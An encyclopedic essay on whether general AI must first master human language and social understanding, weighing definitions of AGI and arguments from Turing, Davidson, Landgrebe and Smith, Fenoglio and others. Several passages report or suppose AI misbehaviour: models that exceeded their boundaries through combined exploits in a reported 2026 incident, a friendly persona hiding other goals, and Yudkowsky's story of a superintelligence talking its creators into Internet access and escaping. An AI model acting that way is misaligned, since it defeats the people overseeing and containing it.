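# Whether artificial general intelligence must first master human language and social understanding

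## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to AGI and how to reach it. Some hold that a machine must learn human language, and learn to understand people, before it can be generally intelligent. Others think general intelligence could arise in a system that has learned neither. A further view is that any generally competent system would automatically be able to perform human tasks, including conversation.

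### Turing's two routes

The disagreement goes back to the beginnings of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) hoped that machines would one day compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and he ended by asking where to start. He wrote that many people would start with a very abstract activity, such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted both tried.

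Turing had already argued for teaching over programming. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working for fifty years and discarding none of their work, might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. It seemed quicker to him to write a "child machine" with little in it and then educate it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could aim the next change at it.

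Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments. Whatever it did just before a punishment would become less likely, and whatever it did just before a reward would become more likely. Engineers now call this reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results instead of showing it examples of the right behaviour. Turing argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language, which could be a symbolic one. He took Helen Keller's education as proof that a pupil can learn without sight as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

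Both routes have modern versions. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Each win or loss serves as the reward. Because no teacher has to give these signals, a machine can collect millions of them, and Turing's worry about their scarcity is much less serious wherever someone can write down the rules and the score. The modern version of the English lessons is the language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The network receives a stretch of text, predicts what follows, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Unlike Turing's child, it learns without anyone pointing at objects.

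### Three claims

The **priority claim** is that a machine must master human language and social cognition before it can be generally intelligent. The **independence claim** is that general intelligence could develop without human language or an understanding of people. The **entailment claim** is that general competence would enable a system to do the tasks people do, including dealing with people.

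Priority and independence contradict each other. The priority claim covers every possible machine, so a single machine that became generally intelligent without language or any grasp of people would disprove it and prove independence. Failed attempts to build such a machine can make independence less likely but can't disprove it, because someone could always try another design.

The entailment claim is compatible with independence. Under both, a machine can reach general intelligence without first being skilled with people, and under entailment it gains that skill as a result. One could also accept independence but reject entailment, and expect a machine that is highly intelligent but remains very bad at dealing with people.

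The implications of the entailment claim depend largely on what "could" means. If it means that a system can converse as soon as it becomes generally intelligent, then every generally intelligent machine has the skill, and independence can only be a claim about how the machine became intelligent. If it means that the system could learn to converse after some exposure to people, then a machine might be generally intelligent for years without knowing a word of any human language. The second, weaker reading is more plausible, because no system, however intelligent, could know the Hungarian for "bread" without having encountered any Hungarian.

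A capable machine that talks well does little to decide between priority and entailment, since people on both sides expect to see one. Deciding between them would require evidence about which ability came first and whether it helped to produce the other.

The priority claim also has two parts, one about language and one about social cognition, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Social cognition is the set of abilities used to perceive, predict and interact with other minds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes in it the reading of faces and tones of voice, social skills such as negotiation and deception, and theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

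The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In the standard version, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, a second doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks a child where the first doll will look when she returns. To answer "in the basket", the child has to predict from what the doll believes rather than from where the marble is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler, related test for machines. Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know. This tests whether the machine can tell Mary's knowledge from its own, but does not ask it to predict what she will do next.

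A system might pass such tests by reasoning about beliefs or by having learned from many stories about people. "Human model" here means whatever a system has learned that lets it predict or imitate people, so it covers both cases.

### What "must" can mean

Writers who say that a machine must master language first may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

People who say AGI must first master human language and social understanding may mean this as a matter of definition. If being able to talk with people is part of what "AGI" means, a machine that cannot do so is not AGI, and no experiment could show otherwise.

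The claim may be causal, meaning that learning a language builds general intelligence and nothing else does. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue for something close to this. They describe words as compact abstractions that make hard ideas easy to handle. People without number words, for example, struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a numerate culture. A vocabulary is also the work of many minds over many generations, so a learner easily picks up ideas that almost nobody could have invented alone. They therefore expect networks trained only on nonlinguistic data to do well at the kinds of intelligence found in animals, but to struggle with sophisticated theory of mind, analogy, and learning a wide set of skills unrelated to survival. They propose testing this directly by training networks with and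 without language and comparing them on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. Their prediction is weaker than the claim that language must come first, because a system that struggles may still succeed, slowly or at great expense.

Or they may mean only that language comes first in practice, because it is the route that has worked. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that around 2017 the company saw steady returns from scaling up several projects, including self-play, robotics and language modelling, and that the language work proved the most notable in retrospect. A laboratory that tries three routes and gets results soonest from one has learned something about costs and the supply of data, but rather little about how far the other two could lead. Turing's own case for a teaching language was also practical, since he argued that language would greatly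 reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

### Definitions of AGI

The definition of AGI determines how much of the dispute is about words. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the definitions by two questions. The first is whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

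Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by human tasks, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence built on a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. Reading and writing together make up one of the ten, and theory of mind is worth 2%, so a machine that lacked these but was perfect at everything else would score at most 88%. Its actual score would be well below that, because speech recognition and speaking are worth another 7% and most of the remaining questions are posed in words. Language is also far from enough under this definition. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, got full marks for reading and writing and for theory of mind but scored only 57% overall, with zero for storing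 new long-term memories.

Burnell and colleagues draw on cognitive science to reach a similar conclusion. They list ten faculties, propose to compare machines with a representative sample of adults on each, and hold that a system that lags behind people in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Social cognition is one of the ten, and in their notes on reading comprehension they call for mastery of at least one language. They caution that some aspects of human cognition may turn out not to matter in machines, and that how a given weakness affects real work still needs empirical study.

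Under any definition of this kind, the entailment claim is trivially true. An AGI can do everything on the list, and the list includes dealing with people, so an AGI can deal with people. This follows from the definition alone, so we learn nothing about minds from it. The definition also makes half of the priority claim true, because a machine needs language to qualify. But a machine could learn language last and still qualify, so the definition gives no reason why language should come first.

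The answer also depends on whether the machine must master the whole list or only most of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The top level requires the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, and the level below requires success in the majority of task domains. OpenAI's charter likewise refers to systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. A machine could meet a threshold of "most" while failing at conversation.

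François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, he argues, because a developer can produce skill at any known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wants tests to avoid everything people acquire after birth, including language and even learned symbols such as arrows. The tests would rely only on assumptions that infants seem to start with, about objects, small numbers, space, and agents that pursue goals.

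So the requirements exclude language but include a little social understanding, because a test-taker may need to see that one moving shape is chasing another. Chollet takes these assumptions to be largely shared with other primates, so they fall far short of mastery of human social life. But he also ties intelligence to a scope of application, and argues that researchers can yet assess only the space of human-relevant tasks. Conversation is surely one of those tasks, so by his measure a machine that could not learn to converse would be somewhat less general, though not disqualified, since he treats generality as a matter of degree. Only definitions that make no reference to humans, such as Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers all computable environments, leave the entailment claim wholly open.

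Goldfeder and colleagues object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. They argue that people specialize in what evolution needed them to do and fail to notice what they cannot do; Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only compared with other people. Their point about the word "general" is fair, but their proposal, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, still seems to include dealing with people.

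Neither family of definitions is reliable on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, and that Chollet's can be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. If a machine trained without language did well on such puzzles, that would be weak evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on language.

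### Senses of "alien"

People who believe in a route to general intelligence unlike ours often call the result an alien intelligence. "Alien" can refer to several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish most of these properties in *Xeno-Interpretability*.

An intelligence can be alien in origin because it came from computation rather than from evolution and upbringing. It can also be alien in its abilities, far above people at some things and below them at others. Pachocki uses "alien" in both senses. An intelligence can also have alien goals. For this sense, Pierucci and colleagues cite a hypothesis, discussed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, that a language model's friendly manner is an act put on by an underlying agent with its own psychology. An intelligence can produce alien ideas, which people were unlikely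 to reach but can follow once they see them. Pierucci and colleagues also propose that it might use concepts that people cannot grasp at all.

Every language model is alien in origin, but it learns from human writing and may share many human concepts. A machine that learned with no human data would also be alien in origin, and very probably in profile, but its engineers might have given it an ordinary goal. A general intelligence that arose without language or an understanding of people would be enough to establish the independence claim. Strange goals or ungraspable concepts are neither necessary nor sufficient. Pachocki does move from origin to goals, but only to caution that developers cannot assume machine intelligence follows human principles by default, since it comes from a different process.

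### A machine that cannot converse

Suppose engineers build a system that proves new theorems and designs better engines. It has learned from formal statements and from simulations of heat, metal and gas, but not from ordinary language or any record of what people do, and it cannot hold a conversation. Because this system is imaginary, it refutes nothing, but a real one would refute the claim that a machine must master human language and social understanding before it can do such work.

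| Definition of AGI | Does the machine count? | Priority claim | Independence claim | Entailment claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything on a list of human tasks (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Untouched | No support | Untouched |
| Does most human tasks | Only if it can do a great deal besides theorems and engines | Refuted, if it counts | Established, if it counts | Refuted if "could" means "already can" |
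| Learns new tasks efficiently (Chollet) | Yes, if it picks up unfamiliar tasks quickly | Refuted | Established | Open until someone tries to teach it to converse |

If the machine does not count as AGI, it cannot be a counterexample to the priority claim, however good its engines are. But a defender who uses the list of human tasks to exclude it protects the claim by giving up its causal content. Excluding the machine also does not make it less important. As Pachocki observes, an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human capabilities, without matching all of them.

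Under Chollet's definition, the engineers would have to give the machine unfamiliar problems and see how little experience it needed to solve them. The theorems and engines would not be enough, since they might reflect only a vast amount of practice in two fields. If the machine passed, the causal reading of the priority claim would be false. The practical reading could still be true, for instance if language models had become generally intelligent some years earlier or had designed the machine.

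The entailment claim would then depend on a further experiment, in which the engineers give the machine recordings, texts and people to talk to. The claim would gain support if the machine became fluent with a reasonable amount of time and resources. If the machine kept mastering new technical fields but still could not follow a conversation or predict what a customer would do, that would seriously weaken the claim, at least for anyone whose definition of general intelligence did not already include conversation.

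## Philosophical arguments about language, thought and possible minds

Some philosophers would deny that a machine can think if it shares no language with anyone, even if it can design engines. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for this view in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). If he is right, a creature needs a language and an understanding of other minds before it can have any beliefs. Anyone who holds that general intelligence requires beliefs would have to accept something close to the priority claim.

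### Davidson on thought and language

Davidson's argument is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. In *Rational Animals*, he uses them as a criterion of rationality for animals and for anything else, but declines to decide whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came about. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he distinguishes the more specific activities that require thought from the many abilities that let an animal get around and tell important things apart, even without language.

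The argument runs as follows:

1. A creature that hopes, fears or wants anything must also have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief means grasping that one can be wrong, because the world may differ from how one takes it to be.
4. Only a creature that interprets other speakers can grasp this.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs, hopes or fears.

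Few people dispute that hopes and fears require beliefs. A man who fears that his cat has run away must believe that he has a cat. Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires a concept of belief is more surprising, since it seems that a dog could believe there is a cat in a tree without having any views about beliefs. Davidson supports his claim with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man is surprised, which for Davidson is more than being startled, because he notices that what he believed was false and so has a belief about a belief. A creature that could not do this might change its behaviour as circumstances changed, but it would never see itself as having made a mistake, and Davidson thinks it would have no beliefs at all.

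Davidson argues that the idea of a mistake requires language, using a comparison with triangulation, in which a surveyor finds an object's distance by taking bearings from two points. When a lone animal reacts to a cat, a chain of causes runs from the cat through the light to the animal's eyes and brain. Nothing settles which link in the chain the reaction is about, or when the reaction would count as wrong. If two creatures react to the cat and also to each other, their lines of sight meet at the cat, and a difference between their reactions raises the question of which one is wrong. Davidson holds that they can grasp this question only if each knows that they share a world, and that they can know this only through communication. On his account, people gain knowledge of other minds and of a shared world together, rather than starting with private thoughts and working outwards to other people.

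### Replies from infants and animals

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, tests Davidson's argument against experiments in psychology. She grants that all the attitudes depend on belief, but finds that "concept of belief" can mean several things and that no single meaning makes all of his premises true.

On a demanding reading, a child has the concept of belief when she can pass the false-belief task, which most developmental psychologists say happens at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they believe anything. These children can speak, so they are not examples of thought without language, but they do show that one can have beliefs without having the concept of belief in this sense. This contradicts Davidson's premise that belief requires the concept of belief. Some psychologists reply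 that the usual task is hard for other reasons, such as the amount of language it involves, and that infants of fifteen months already expect people to act on false beliefs. If they are right, Davidson's other premise, that the concept requires language, is false, because children of that age have very little language. Several laboratories have since failed to reproduce infant findings of this kind, but one of the two premises fails whether or not infants have the concept.

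On a much less demanding reading, having the concept of belief just means understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson probably meant this, since he treated surprise as the sign of it. But infants show surprise long before they speak. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen and then put a second toy there. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy than if they saw two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies suggests that an infant needs only a mental image of the expected scene, a way to compare that image with what it sees, and a tendency to trust its eyes over the image.

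Davidson could answer that an infant who looks longer is not surprised in his sense, because the infant may only register a mismatch, whereas the man with the empty pocket thinks that he was wrong. Roskies's standard is very low. A language model in training also registers mismatches, and few people would say that this alone gives it a concept of reality. But if Davidson requires more than registering a mismatch, he needs to show why belief requires more, and the coin example does not show this. A dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to have a false belief about where the cat is, whether or not it ever thinks about its beliefs.

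Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which a creature must be able to attribute mental states to others but need not understand false belief. Chimpanzees seem to take account of what a rival can see, so some of this ability does not depend on language. She admits that the evidence is least settled here. She finds no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs, as such, to one another, and grants that this might require language or at least symbols. Even so, Davidson has not explained why a creature must attribute beliefs to others to have its own.

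She argues that readers confuse two ideas. A believer plausibly needs some sense that the world can differ from expectation, and a full theory of belief plausibly requires language, but the argument needs a single idea that is both necessary for belief and dependent on language.

Triangulation does not show that thought requires language, because two animals can respond to the same object and to each other through action alone. Roskies adds that another creature can teach an infant that the world is independent of the infant only if the infant already takes that creature to be part of the outside world. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, also concludes that triangulation helps only minimally to explain how thoughts come to be about objective things, which is the problem Davidson wanted it to solve.

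Davidson also argues from the precision of thought. Suppose a dog chases a cat up a maple. If nothing about the dog could settle whether it thinks that the cat went up the maple or only that the cat went up the tree, perhaps it has no definite thought. Roskies replies that this would make language necessary only if nothing else could give a thought definite content, which Davidson does not show. She also questions whether all human beliefs are so definite. Even if thought had to have the structure of a language, that language might be internal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that creatures think in a "language of thought", which they could have without speaking or understanding any public language.

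Roskies claims that Davidson has failed to show that animals lack beliefs, but she does not claim to have proved that they have them. The philosopher Diana Couto defends Davidson, arguing that he meant only to show that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not to deny that they do. On that reading, his argument does not limit what a machine without language could be, though it would limit what its engineers could know about it.

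### What Davidson's argument would mean for a machine

Even if Davidson's argument were sound, it would not show that artificial general intelligence must first master human language and social understanding. The argument requires a language and someone to talk to, but neither has to be human. Two machines that shared a physical environment, signalled to each other about it and corrected each other's mistakes might meet the requirement without encountering a person.

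Davidson accepts that creatures without thoughts can make fine discriminations and act successfully. If the engine-designing machine produced a better engine than any engineer, a defender of his view could deny that it believed anything about engines. The machine might still qualify as AGI, since most definitions concern what a system can do or learn to do.

Davidson also considered fluent conversation insufficient. In a 1990 essay, he discussed Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that the machine's answers give evidence that it has mastered the syntax of a language, but not that it means anything by its words. To know that it does, as Cavell summarizes him, a judge must see which things in a shared world cause the machine's responses, and the machine must have a history of dealing with those things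 and with other speakers. Turing's child machine, taught by pointing, would have had such a history, but a network trained only on text has at best an indirect one. So for Davidson, whether a machine's words have ever been connected to the world matters more than the order in which it acquires language and other abilities.

### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

In his 1973 lecture *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson argued that the idea of a language no human could ever translate makes no sense. If he was right, two machines could not develop one. People often say that different cultures or species see the world through different conceptual schemes. Davidson held that having a scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes would differ completely only if nobody could translate either language into the other. He then asked what would make untranslatable sounds a language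 at all.

One answer is that the language organizes the world or experience. But a person can organize only something that has parts, as one organizes a closet by arranging its shirts and shoes. If the foreigners' language sorts the same shirts and shoes, some of their words will be about them, and we can start translating.

The other answer is that the language fits the facts, which for Davidson means only that many of its sentences are true. The foreign scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of this form for every sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the sentence quoted in the first. Davidson concluded that our idea of truth depends on translation, so we have no concept of a language that is true but untranslatable.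 Partial differences are possible, but an interpreter can find them only against a background of agreement, because to work out what the speakers' words mean, she has to assume that they are mostly right.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the limits of what we can conceive are not the limits of what there is. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They talk and know many things, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If nobody else existed and one of them speculated that there were truths none of them could ever conceive, that person would be right, and a follower of Davidson who called this meaningless would be wrong. There could likewise be beings who understand truths that we never could, and those truths might hold even if no such beings exist.

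This seems convincing about single concepts and theories. It is less convincing as a case of a wholly untranslatable mind, because we could translate nearly everything the permanent nine-year-olds said, and they could follow much of our talk about food and weather. Whether translation could fail totally therefore still depends on Davidson's link between truth and translation. That link is also open to doubt, because it may show only that we would have no grounds for calling something a language. Ellis makes a related point about Davidson's whole approach in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, arguing that the deep connection Davidson sees between interpretation and the nature of mind rests on a prior and controversial view.

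The independence claim can be true even if the machine's thoughts are translatable. Human engineers could probably interpret some of its internal states as being about heat, metal and gas, even though the machine itself would not know a word of any human language.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also treat language as central, but they argue that nobody will ever build AGI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they call mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI" (quoted in Rapaport 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*), and they think no machine can meet that condition.

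Landgrebe and Smith's general argument is that a machine could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software. This would require a predictive model of the brain, which they consider impossible because the brain is a complex system, meaning one whose behaviour no mathematical model can predict well enough for engineering. They therefore conclude that there can be no AGI. They find the same difficulty in conversation, where what a speaker means depends on shared knowledge and on intentions that shift from moment to moment. In their view, nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. That prediction has fared badly, because Rapaport noted in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses already, though he denied that it understands them, and language models have since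 passed versions of Turing's test.

Landgrebe and Smith could say that fluent conversation falls short of mastery. But the more abilities they count as part of mastery, the less their claim is about language in particular. If mastering a language takes an adult's full reasoning, memory and worldly judgement, then it is sufficient for AGI, because it includes most of what people mean by AGI. GPT-5's results show that mastery in a narrower sense is not sufficient, at least as Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI.

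Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, mainly objects to the demand that machines emulate people. In his terms, a machine emulates a person if it gets a result by the same steps, and simulates the person if it gets the same result by any method. Most AI researchers want only simulation, and general intelligence does not seem to require more. A perfect emulation would also have to copy a particular person, because there is no generic human brain. Human-level intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

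People don't need perfect models either. They drive, talk and respond to emergencies with very incomplete knowledge, sometimes badly. Rapaport asks why a machine should have to do better to count as intelligent. A model that left nothing out might even be useless, just as a description of every atom of gas in a balloon wouldn't help the balloonist.

He also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of treating present ignorance as impossibility. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no future discovery could produce one that does. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in this strict sense, but their evidence is that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg did not expect a revolution that would change this. Mathematicians have surprised people before, and nobody could have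 foreseen calculus from the mathematics of hunter-gatherers.

These objections seriously weaken the impossibility argument. They also weaken the claim that AGI needs language, since Landgrebe and Smith's main reason for modelling AGI so closely on people was that they saw no other way to build it. However, Rapaport does not show that another way will work.

### Minds without people at the centre

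*The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, considers what machines might be like if they don't have to copy people. It proposes surveying what different systems can do and which mechanisms enable them to do it, instead of arguing about which things have minds. Adults, infants, chimpanzees and mice all differ in these respects, and machines add many more cases. Sloman expected to find many smaller discontinuities rather than one sharp boundary between minds and everything else or a smooth scale from less mind to more, because a system either has a certain mechanism or lacks it. For example, some systems can store one goal while working on another, and some can monitor their own reasoning.

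This view divides "language" into several abilities. Sloman had argued some years earlier that an animal or machine needs structured internal representations to perceive and plan, and that these come before any language used for communication. If so, a system could have much of what makes language useful for thinking without being able to talk to anyone. But the survey does not show which abilities can exist without the others. Two mechanisms may be distinct in theory even if one depends on the other in every system anyone could realistically build.

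Robert French applied a similar idea to conversation in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there who want to know what flight is agree that something can certainly fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this test, so failing it would show very little. French thought that Turing's test has the same defect, and that it detects a specifically human, culturally shaped kind of intelligence.

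French supported his argument with questions that draw on associations people are barely aware of. A judge might ask for ratings of "Flugblogs" as the name of a new breakfast cereal, or of dry leaves as a hiding place. People tend to give similar ratings because they have similar bodies and have lived in similar surroundings. The judge could survey a group of people beforehand and compare the candidates' answers with theirs. French expected a machine that had not lived a human life to be exposed by its answers, however intelligent it was.

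French underestimated how much of this experience leaves traces in writing. Peter Turney argued in a 2001 reply that a program could produce such humanlike ratings from statistics on which words occur together on web pages, and language models draw on far more text than Turney's program did. This supports French's main point. If a system can pick up human associations from text without having lived a human life, these answers are poor evidence about how it became intelligent, and a very capable system that had no access to the text could fail.

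Pei Wang's definition of intelligence does not mention people. According to Rapaport, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited memory and computing power, has to respond in real time, and may at any moment face a task for which nobody prepared it. A program that looks up the right answer in a complete table is not intelligent in this sense, however many answers it gets right, because it never lacks the knowledge or resources it needs.

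Rapaport uses Wang's definition to argue against the demand for perfection, since it includes working with incomplete knowledge as part of intelligence. The definition also bears on the independence claim. A machine could adapt to an environment without people, and so be intelligent by Wang's standard, without any grasp of language or other minds. In an office, however, the same machine would have to deal with people in order to adapt. The definition is very permissive, though, because simple animals also adapt with limited knowledge and resources. A machine could therefore satisfy it and still be far from AGI.

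### Intelligence as a human social practice

Some philosophers think that all of these proposals wrongly assume that intelligence is something a system has by itself. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that intelligence belongs to shared human practices, in which people judge one another's claims, demand reasons and hold one another responsible. On this view, it is not a capacity that engineers could move from a brain to a computer.

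Fenoglio builds on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the uses of language to games with publicly shared rules. A calculator can produce results that match the rules of addition, but for Wittgenstein, following those rules also means belonging to a practice in which people can correct one another and justify their answers. Fenoglio combines this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and listeners keep track of whether she is entitled to it. When a person talks with a language model, Fenoglio says, only the person does any of this. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences, and an output that nobody uses has no standing.

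On Fenoglio's account, more capability would not change this. The engine-designing machine might have a richer internal model of the world, but that model would just be a more elaborate product for people to interpret. His view is stricter than the priority claim, because even complete fluency in human language would not make the machine intelligent in his sense. It would first need a position among people who could challenge it and hold it to account. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

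It is hard to see how an engineer could use this. Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could satisfy his criterion, and he declines to take sides between competing designs. He accepts that a flight controller can be extraordinarily reliable, but calls this operational performance rather than agency. He draws a similar distinction for a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal combined unforeseen exploits and went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution and insists that people remain responsible. He may well be right about responsibility, but his description does not change what the models did, so his view is compatible with machines that outperform people at everything.

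The argument also leaves unclear why the practice must be human. Wittgenstein and Brandom give reasons to think that rules need a community. Fenoglio discusses an experiment in which interacting language models developed shared conventions, and replies that these count as norms only if people take them up at some stage. But a group of machines that corrected and penalized one another over a long period would seem to have at least some of what he says a community provides. He needs a further reason to exclude such a group, just as Davidson would need one to exclude two machines that talk only to each other.

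Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also thinks that general intelligence has collective preconditions, but he treats this as a testable claim. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, he lists twenty-three constraints that he thinks any general intelligence must meet. He derives five predictions from them and states what result would count against each. His anthropological evidence includes the work of Joseph Henrich, who attributes human success to knowledge that accumulates as people learn from one another over generations. On this view, even the cleverest individual depends on institutions and on knowledge passed on by others.

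Bakshi acknowledges that this approach is limited by a sample of one, since humans are the only general intelligence available for study. He tries to deal with this by keeping only the constraints that any general intelligence would need. But to apply this rule he has to judge what minds very different from ours would need, which is the point in dispute. For example, human knowledge accumulates through teaching, but we can't infer from this whether a machine would need a society or could get by with a large memory and copies of itself.

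### What is conceivable and what is likely

Philosophical argument can show whether a description contradicts itself. Nobody has yet found a contradiction in the idea of a generally competent machine that knows no human language. Davidson came closest, but even if every step of his argument held, it would rule out only thought without any language, not the machine's competence. The independence claim is therefore conceivable on any definition of AGI that does not include conversation or other dealings with people.

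Showing that a general intelligence without language is conceivable does not show how likely anyone is to build one. It is also conceivable that someone could have built a working computer in ancient Rome. To estimate the likelihood, we would need to know how far a system can get on other kinds of data, how much the training would cost, and whether anyone would pay for it when text is plentiful and already works. Two engineers could agree about Davidson, Nagel and Wang and still disagree about whether to train on language. The fact that human minds develop among speakers does not settle much either, since a single example cannot show which of its features a general intelligence needs. Animals, people who have lost their language through brain damage, and machines trained in different ways provide further cases, in which some of these features occur without the others.

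## Whether general competence brings competence with people

If engineers did build a general intelligence that knew no human language, they would soon want to know whether it could learn one. According to the entailment claim it could, because dealing with people is one task among many. The argument runs as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system can succeed in a wide range of environments.
2. Some of these environments contain people, whose behaviour affects whether the system succeeds.
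3. People's behaviour follows patterns that a learner can find in data.
4. So a generally intelligent system that has such data can learn to predict people and to deal with them.

This argument supports only the weaker reading of the claim, that the system could learn to converse after some exposure to people. The third premise is surely true to some degree, since language models have learned a great deal about how people talk from recorded text alone. The conclusion is less secure, because a system may succeed in a wide range of environments without succeeding in all of them, and "such data" could mean a few minutes of video or a whole library.

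### Yudkowsky's aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave a very strong version of the argument in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines a world of people rather smarter than us, who notice that stars are brightening or dimming, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half they have received about four million bits, which form a grid. Over the following years they work out that the grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive every ten years, and physicists use them to infer many of the objects' laws of motion. Much later, people see that some of the objects have tentacles and are making signs, and that the senders are trying to teach them to say "rock".

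The people conclude that the senders are not very bright, and that their own world is a simulation on the senders' computer. Evolutionary psychologists guess how the senders evolved and how they think, and the people plan how to persuade them to let humanity out. The people need about thirty minutes of the senders' time to learn their psychology and talk them into providing Internet access. The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

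The people in the story stand for a superintelligent machine, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. One more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and it carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything humans achieve. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

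The story is a poor guide to a machine that has never encountered anyone. Before the first star flickers, its people already have language, theory of mind and a science of how evolution shapes behaviour, and they apply these to the senders. A machine that had only ever designed engines would also need to form the idea of a mind. Nothing in the story suggests that it couldn't, but its people start with the abilities that the priority claim is about.

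*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a post by a computational physicist, disputes the claim about the apple. The physicist grants that the first two or three frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds, and that a machine might infer solid objects and three dimensions from an apple that had turned slightly. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam could never detect it. Henry Cavendish needed special equipment to measure this kind of force, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. Near the end, the physicist reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

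Commenters replied that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory once someone has the right mathematics. Even if so, the point about relevant data also applies to people. A video of a falling rock contains almost no information about human psychology. A very clever reader could learn more from a catalogue of commercial engines, by estimating how strong mechanics' hands are, how much noise people tolerate and what they will pay to save fuel. The physicist admits that no real AGI would have as little data as two frames. Limited data are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for a machine whose builders keep it away from human records.

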